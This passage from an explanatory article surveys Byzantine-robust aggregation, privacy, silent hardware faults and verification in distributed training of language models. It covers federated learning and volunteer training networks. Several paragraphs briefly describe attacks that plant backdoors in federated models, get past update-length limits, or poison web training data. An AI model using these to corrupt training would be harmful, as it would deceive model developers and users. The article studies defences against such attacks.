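Gaucher and his co-authors found a sharper condition. They measure the honest network by its algebraic connectivity, μ. If all links have weight 1, this is the smallest possible value of

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over honest links / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² over honest participants

for any numbers xᵢ that are not all equal, where x̄ is their average. A small μ means that two parts of the network can hold very different values although few linked pairs disagree. Gaucher and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an improvement on every network with a given μ and b unless

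2b < μ

where b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has. Their practical clipping rule needs 4b < μ. Nobody knows whether a practical rule can close this gap.

If everyone can communicate with everyone, μ is the number of honest participants, so the first condition requires fewer than a third of participants to be Byzantine and the second fewer than a fifth. In the hospital network, μ equals the number of mainland hospitals that the island can reach. With two attackers next to it, the island needs links to at least five mainland hospitals to meet the first condition and nine to meet the second. Two links were enough against the attack above, but the theorem covers the worst network with a given μ, and a particular network may withstand more attackers.

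An operator cannot verify either condition, because μ describes only the honest part of the network, which the operator cannot identify. The same network may be safe if the attackers are spread out and unsafe if they surround one hospital. Gaucher and his co-authors also designed an attack that uses the network's structure to push the two parts most weakly connected to each other in opposite directions. They tested it on MNIST, where it disrupted ClippedGossip and the neighbour-dropping rule more than two older attacks did. Their own clipping rule withstood it.

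Weak connections can reduce accuracy even without attackers. In one of He's tests, one group held the digits 0 to 4, the other held 5 to 9, and a single link joined them. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the first group's models reached only 50% accuracy, because the one message from the other group always looked like an outlier. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip averaging, since it shortens an unusual message but still uses it.

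### A server that reads too much

A server may run the rule correctly and still use the gradients to learn about participants' data. Several attacks can determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and some can reconstruct whole records from a gradient. A hospital that never shares its records may still reveal them through the gradients it sends.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the participants' updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks random, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds the messages.

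This protection conflicts with robust aggregation. In the five-number example, the server would learn only that the total is 14.1. It could not tell whether one participant had sent a 10 or all five had sent about 2.8. The median, Krum and spectral filters have to compare individual contributions, which secure aggregation hides.

Touat and his co-authors describe several compromises. BREA shows the server the distances between updates, which is enough for Multi-Krum. SHARE securely adds up the updates within random groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages, so one attacker can spoil its whole group, as with bucketing. Both systems still reveal something about the participants. Cryptography can also hide everything while the machines run the robust rule, but sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation.

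### Noise for privacy

Hiding the updates isn't enough if the finished model reveals the data. Differential privacy limits what any output can reveal about one record. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ′

where ε and δ′ are small numbers. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ′, one patient's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Participants who don't trust the server can achieve this by adding random noise to their gradients before sending them.

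The noise also spreads out the honest participants' values, which makes attackers harder to spot. In the five-number example, the honest numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.15. If each honest participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the honest numbers typically rises to about 0.9, and a Byzantine participant's value of 2 no longer stands out. A rule's squared error is guaranteed to be at most κ times the honest variance, so this bound grows about 35-fold.

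*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proved that any amount of such noise violates the condition behind older guarantees such as Krum's 2017 theorem, because the noise does not shrink along with the gradient. In the paper's experiments, models could still become reasonably accurate with larger samples per round, because each record then has less influence on the gradient and needs less noise to hide it.

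### Privacy, robustness and accuracy

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* gives the minimum cost of having both protections when the server is curious. If each participant has m records and the model has d parameters, the excess loss is at least of order

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and it grows with the size of the model. The third is the familiar cost of robustness when honest participants hold different data. The second is an extra cost that arises only when a method provides both. Doubling every participant's records divides the two privacy terms by four but does nothing to the third.

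The extra error under SMEA is f/d times the error from privacy alone, where f is the number of attackers and d is the number of parameters, so it is negligible with four attackers and a million parameters. SMEA averages the group of inputs whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. For strongly convex losses, momentum and SMEA together match the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, although SMEA is too slow when there are many participants. With a median, whose guarantee depends on the total variance, the extra error is multiplied by a further factor of d, making it about f times the error from privacy alone.

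The conflict arises because participants add noise before aggregation. According to the *Trilemma* paper, earlier work found that privacy and robustness help each other when participants can trust the server with their data. An ideal system would therefore aggregate the exact contributions without letting anyone see them, then add noise.

### Giskard

Giskard, a system designed by Touat and colleagues, does this without a server. It finds the median of each coordinate through a series of yes-or-no questions. The participants start with a known range and count how many of them have a value at or below its midpoint. If more than half do, they continue searching in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

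In the five-number example, a Byzantine participant that answers as if its value were 10 leads the search to 1.1. If it always answers yes, the search ends at 1.0. It cannot send a huge number, because each answer is a single bit.

To keep the answers secret, Giskard organises the participants into a tree of small, randomly chosen committees:

1. Each participant splits its answer into random-looking shares and gives one to each member of a committee. A quarter of the members could not reconstruct the answer.
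2. The committee checks that the hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by verifying that b(1 − b) = 0, and replaces any invalid answer with 0.
3. Members add up their shares, and each committee passes its hidden total up the tree.
4. The top committee adds random noise, reveals only the noisy count, and announces the next midpoint.

The security proof assumes that fewer than a quarter of all participants are Byzantine, that the attackers chose these participants before the protocol started, and that messages arrive within a known time. It also requires certified identities.

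Touat and colleagues tested the accuracy of this median without the cryptography, using 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine. That is just outside the range the security proof covers. The table shows the best accuracy each rule reached under the attack from *Fall of Empires*. A smaller α means participants' data differ more.

| Dataset | α | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
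| MNIST | 1 | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 21% | 26% | 59% |

Like other medians, Giskard's is weak when honest participants differ, and CAF does much better without privacy noise. With the noise, Giskard can do better than CAF. In a simulation with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, Giskard's median beat two methods that add noise before aggregation in 11 of 12 settings. Under the same attack with ε = 100, it reached 63.1%, compared with 16.0% for CAF with noisy gradients. But ε = 100 is a very weak privacy guarantee, since e^100 is a 44-digit number.

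The main obstacle is the amount of data participants must exchange. Touat and his co-authors calculated this amount from formulas rather than by running the system on a million machines. With a million participants, 5% of them Byzantine, the busiest participant would send and receive 146 gigabytes, compared with 45 terabytes if a single committee did all the work. With 20% Byzantine participants, the figures rise to 3.1 and 44 petabytes.

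These amounts are for the median of a single number, and they grow in proportion to the number of parameters. With 1,000 participants, 10% of them Byzantine, the busiest one would handle 392 gigabytes per number. In one training round for the small image classifier used to test CAF, which has 431,080 parameters, that participant would therefore handle about 170 petabytes, which would take more than 40 years at one gigabit per second. With a million participants, 10% of them Byzantine, almost 90% of the busiest participant's communication goes into generating the noise jointly, so a more efficient way to do that would save the most. Even without that part, training neural networks would require far too much communication.

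## Do real training systems work this way?

Mostly they don't. Robust aggregation rules are meant for an operator who cannot tell which participants are bad, but many operators can find out. A company can test its own machines, and a project that uses strangers' computers can check some of their work. Federated learning on phones and in hospitals comes closest to the setting the theory assumes, but even there the simplest defences may be enough against many attacks.

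### Chips that miscalculate

A chip with a hidden defect may return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 processors. Google estimated one such event every week or two for its Gemini models. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 419 unexpected interruptions in the same 54 days, so silent corruption caused about 1.4% of them. The six interruptions amount to roughly one for every 400 years of a single processor's work, counting only the errors that somebody noticed.

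To find out what unnoticed errors do, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every calculation. Healthy machines produced identical results under this setup, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

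The defects varied widely. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in the same test. Single values could be off by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. Errors were also intermittent, and one machine trained a model correctly for 450 steps before it began to go wrong.

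When models trained from scratch on faulty machines, their loss looked the same as on healthy machines, but their parameters drifted away from those of the healthy versions. The drift grew at similar rates on most machines, whether they made many errors or few, so training itself seems to amplify small differences. Models fine-tuned on faulty machines usually disagreed with the healthy version no more than a model that had seen the same examples in a different order did. But on one question-answering task, a jump in loss near the end of training left one model with zero accuracy, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. Models on two other machines had similar jumps earlier and recovered.

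### Why companies replace the machine

The cloud provider in this study tests each machine after installation and again whenever a customer returns it, partly by training a small language model and comparing the results with known correct values. But a training run can occupy a machine for months, and some of the 15 had passed their tests before they began to fail.

Ma and colleagues found that checksums, which compare simple totals before and after a calculation, did not detect errors reliably. They think the best solution is to repeat some of the work. They propose that a spare set of machines repeat the work of one other set in each step and compare the gradients. Google did something similar for Gemini with its standby machines. Suppose a run trains 128 copies of the model on different data, each on its own set of machines. Adding one spare set would increase the computation by 0.8% and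 allow each copy to be checked once every 128 steps. This would find a constant fault quickly, but it could take a long time to catch one that appears rarely.

Robust aggregation would do little for such a run. If one copy's gradient is off by 5.1%, averaging 128 gradients reduces the error to about 0.04% of a gradient's length. Discarding even one honest gradient would usually change the average by more. The server would also need all 128 gradients to compare them. At two bytes per number, a gradient for 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, so 128 would take up more than 100 terabytes. Ordinary averaging doesn't require collecting all the gradients in one place, because the machines pass along partial sums and add their own gradients to them.

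In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the overhead of robust rules on a much smaller scale. Without any attackers, Multi-Krum added 19% overhead to training in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and Bulyan added 43%. They also discovered that TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run code on any other, so a hostile machine could overwrite the model whichever rule the server used. They patched the software to prevent this. The robust rules' tolerance for damaged gradients had an unexpected benefit, because it let the system use a faster but unreliable network protocol. This made the system six times faster than standard TensorFlow on congested networks.

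Newer protections target hardware faults specifically. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for signs of harmful errors, such as sudden jumps in the loss or the gradient's length, and repeats the latest training step when it finds them. The method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in a model's forward calculations do the most lasting damage in the part that decides which earlier words to consult. Their system repeats only that part and monitors the rest, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

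Xia and colleagues tested their system with artificial faults on two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and Ma and colleagues warn that simulated faults may differ from real ones. Neither method has a guarantee against an attacker. This matters less to a company that owns its chips, because it mainly has to deal with defective chips, which don't adapt to the defence.

### Phones and hospitals

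In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that federated learning on personal devices needs much less protection than robust rules provide, even though an operator cannot test a billion phones. Experiments often assume that at least 20% of participants are hostile, which would mean 200 million out of a billion phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at about 0.1% for attackers who can only falsify data, and 0.01% for those who control what a phone sends. At these levels, attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy did little harm in their experiments, and simple defences such as limiting the length of each update were usually enough.

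These maximum shares are judgements about what attackers could manage, not counts of real attacks. Plain averaging is unsafe even at such low shares. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server contacts 100 per round, about one round in 100 includes an attacker. Without a limit on the length of updates, the attacker could take over the average in any of those rounds. With a limit, it would have about a hundredth of the influence in those rounds and none in the others.

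Google's keyboard app already uses such a limit to protect privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system shortens long updates and adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one user. Shortening updates also limits a hostile phone's influence, provided the phone cannot skip this step. That is hard to ensure if secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

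Backdoors are the strongest objection to the optimistic view, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight of 80,000 participants, exactly 0.01%, planted a backdoor. A length limit would probably have stopped them, but Wang and colleagues later got backdoors past such a limit with larger shares of the participants.

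Small federations are another problem, since one bad hospital out of 20 is already 5% of the participants. Later experiments suggest that one participant can do a lot of harm. In the 2024 tests of adaptive clipping, a single attacker among 17 participants caused large losses of accuracy.

Flower Labs includes Krum, a robust rule, in its federated learning framework, so hospitals can use it, but that doesn't show that anyone relies on it for patient care. EPFL presents ByzFL as a way to test and improve systems before critical use. Guerraoui describes the main challenge as getting from "an animal circus to the real world", and he suggests that Switzerland could build a certification scheme on software like ByzFL.

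### Strangers' computers

Some projects let anyone with suitable hardware help train a language model. The participants are strangers who may cheat for money even if they don't want to damage the model.

In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect described a cautious version of this approach in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that earn high rewards. Strangers' computers only generated the answers, and trusted machines calculated all the updates to the model, so no stranger sent a gradient.

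A stranger might still save money by using a smaller model, stopping answers early or choosing easy problems. The system checks for each of these:

1. A formula selects the problems from the computer's address and the number of answers it has submitted, so the validator can reproduce the selection.
2. While writing an answer, the computer records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. This slows it down by about 1%.
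3. A trusted validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to write the answer, because a model must write token by token but can read a whole text at once.
4. The validator also checks that the answer ended naturally and that the choice of words fits the model's own probabilities.

Valid answers earn a reward and invalid ones a penalty. The validator can check just a random sample because the computers don't know which answers it will choose. A dishonest participant could presumably write several valid answers and submit the one that suits it, but it would have to do the extra computation. Templar Research's *grail-v0* divides the work in a similar way, and its trainer uses only answers that validators have verified.

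Templar's main project accepts updates to the model itself, which is riskier. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which pays participants according to how much they help. A validator gives each participant its own portion of the training text. It then tries out a few of the updates and scores each one by

L(θ) − L(θ − βu)

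where L is the loss on a small random sample, u is the update and β is a small step size. This is Zeno's test without the penalty for length. The validator also checks whether the update reduces the loss more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's update instead of doing the work.

Scores vary greatly between rounds, so Gauntlet ranks participants over time, as a chess league does. In the first run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, the validator tested five participants per round. The system scaled the updates of the 15 highest-ranked participants to equal length and averaged them. Payment rose with the square of the score, so a participant with ten times another's score earned 100 times as much. This discouraged people from splitting their hardware among several accounts.

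*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants joined at some point. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used 16.9 of these updates after scaling them to the median length. Some of the rest failed checks or seemed to be copies, and the system also accepted at most 20 per round. The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%.

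This is good evidence that strangers can train a large model together, but weaker evidence that the method can withstand sabotage. Participants needed at least eight expensive processors each, and the network paid them for useful work. The controlled simulations in the 2025 paper tested one participant that processed twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither was trying to do harm. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and a participant can send one bad update before its rank falls. They chose equal-length updates over more sophisticated robust rules because many of those add overhead or slow training.

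Giving every update the same length limits each participant's influence but doesn't give the average a finite robustness coefficient. Suppose 15 honest participants send the same update and two attackers send its opposite at the same length. A rule with a finite coefficient would return the honest update, but the average is only 13/17 of it. The scores are meant to exclude such attackers, but they measure average loss on small samples, so an update that improves the model in general while planting a rare backdoor could still rank high and earn a payment.

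Nous Research's network Psyche relied on choosing its participants. According to the group's *Democratizing AI*, the network would start with approved participants while its developers worked on verification. Putting verification into practice was "still an open problem", and the developers planned to give the same work to several computers and compare the results using three measures of similarity. Lidin and colleagues confirm that Psyche's first large run, Consilience, admitted only approved participants. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced further runs, including one based on a model with 36 billion parameters.

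CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, has published even less about its defences. The model card for its *Crowd-v1* describes an untrained model of about 658 million parameters for volunteers to train together. The card provides checksums so that volunteers can verify their downloads, but it mentions no check on the updates they send back. The project's software may still include one.

| Project | What strangers supply | Main defence | Who must be trustworthy |
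|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Answers to problems | Fingerprints, checks and penalties | Validator and training machines |
| Templar and Covenant-72B | Model updates | Scores, payment and equal lengths | Validator |
| Psyche's Consilience | Nothing, since participants need approval | Admission | Approved participants |
| CrowdGPT | Computation for training | None described in the model card | Not stated |

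None of these documents describes using a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, Krum or a spectral filter, to combine the updates. Covenant-72B uses a median only to set the updates' length, then averages them. The projects also depend on trusted parties more than terms like "trustless" suggest. Gauntlet allows several validators, each of which puts down a deposit, but in the 2025 version the validator with the largest deposit decided which updates counted.

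### Checking the work by repeating it

Robust rules leave a small error because the server can't verify the gradients it receives. If the operator supplies the data, other machines can recompute the same gradients. Suppose each gradient is assigned to a group of 2f + 1 machines, of which at most f are Byzantine. At least f + 1 machines send the correct answer, so a majority vote recovers it exactly. The server then averages the winning gradients from all the groups and gets the same update as in a run without faults, with no robustness coefficient or lasting error.

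The server needs at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. With only 2f, the f Byzantine machines could all send the same false gradient, leaving the server with a tie. DRACO, a method from 2018, uses error-correcting codes to organise the repeated work. Each machine computes several gradients and sends one combination of them, and the server recovers the correct total from these combinations. This reduces communication, but 2f + 1 machines must still compute each gradient.

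The cost grows quickly with f. To tolerate one Byzantine machine, the operator needs three times as much computation, and to tolerate four, nine times as much. With 18 machines and f = 4, there are only two groups of nine, so all 18 do the useful work of two. If 20% of the machines may be Byzantine, the useful work is

n/(2f + 1) = n/(0.4n + 1)

which is always less than 2.5 machines' worth, even with a million machines. In tests by Damaskinos and colleagues, AggregaThor processed data faster than DRACO and needed less time to learn.

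Detecting an error takes fewer copies of a computation than correcting it. If at most f machines are dishonest, at least one of f + 1 copies comes from an honest machine, so any false answer causes a disagreement, and the operator can order more copies only when that happens. For f = 4, this means five copies instead of nine as long as no machine returns a false answer. A trusted validator reduces the computation further because it can check the work by repeating a small random sample.

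If the validator checks 5% of contributions, a participant that cheats 20 times has about a 36% chance of escaping detection, and one that cheats 100 times has a 0.6% chance. Someone cheating for profit will lose money on average once the penalty is more than 19 times the gain from one successful cheat, because 95% of cheats succeed and 5% are penalized. The same penalty may not deter a saboteur who needs only one bad update to get through. Random checks therefore work best with a limit on each update's influence.

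The table compares the costs. The percentages come from different systems, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Extra cost | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum in AggregaThor | 19% | Limited error with an honest majority |
| Bulyan in AggregaThor | 43% | Tighter limit for each coordinate, if n ≥ 4f + 3 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% to 6.76% | Protection from simulated hardware faults |
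| One spare copy for every 128 | 0.8% | Occasional checks of each copy |
| INTELLECT-2's fingerprints | About 1% for each worker, plus checking | Evidence that an answer came from the right model |
| Majority vote, f = 1 | 200% | The exact gradient |
| Majority vote, f = 4 | 800% | The exact gradient |

Repeating work is harder when participants own different hardware. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Over billions of operations, two honest machines get different gradients. Ma and colleagues avoided this by using identical machines and a fixed order of calculation, but Psyche's participants may have different processors and slightly different copies of the model. Its developers must therefore decide how much difference to allow. A strict limit would reject honest participants, and a loose one would let attackers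 bias every update a little, as in *A Little Is Enough*.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to repeat the work, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out. Some processors can instead sign a statement of which program they ran, which takes less computation but requires the operator to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. The statement also doesn't prove that the arithmetic was right, since a chip with a hidden defect could run the correct program, get a wrong result and still sign it.

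Lidin and colleagues raise a different objection, that exact checks leave no room for improvement. Gauntlet lets participants use more data or better settings than the standard recipe, as long as their updates help. During the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of data, which suggests that participants found improvements.

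### Correct work on bad data

Checking the computation cannot show whether the data are true. If a hospital invents 18-day recoveries, nine machines that process its records correctly will all compute the same gradient, so a vote among them will not expose the false data. Even if hospitals could verify every calculation, they would still need to limit each participant's influence.

The volunteer projects avoid part of this problem by choosing the training text themselves, but unknown authors wrote that text. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on a public collection of web pages. If someone had placed poisoned documents in that collection, honest participants would have trained on them as instructed and passed the check on their assigned text.
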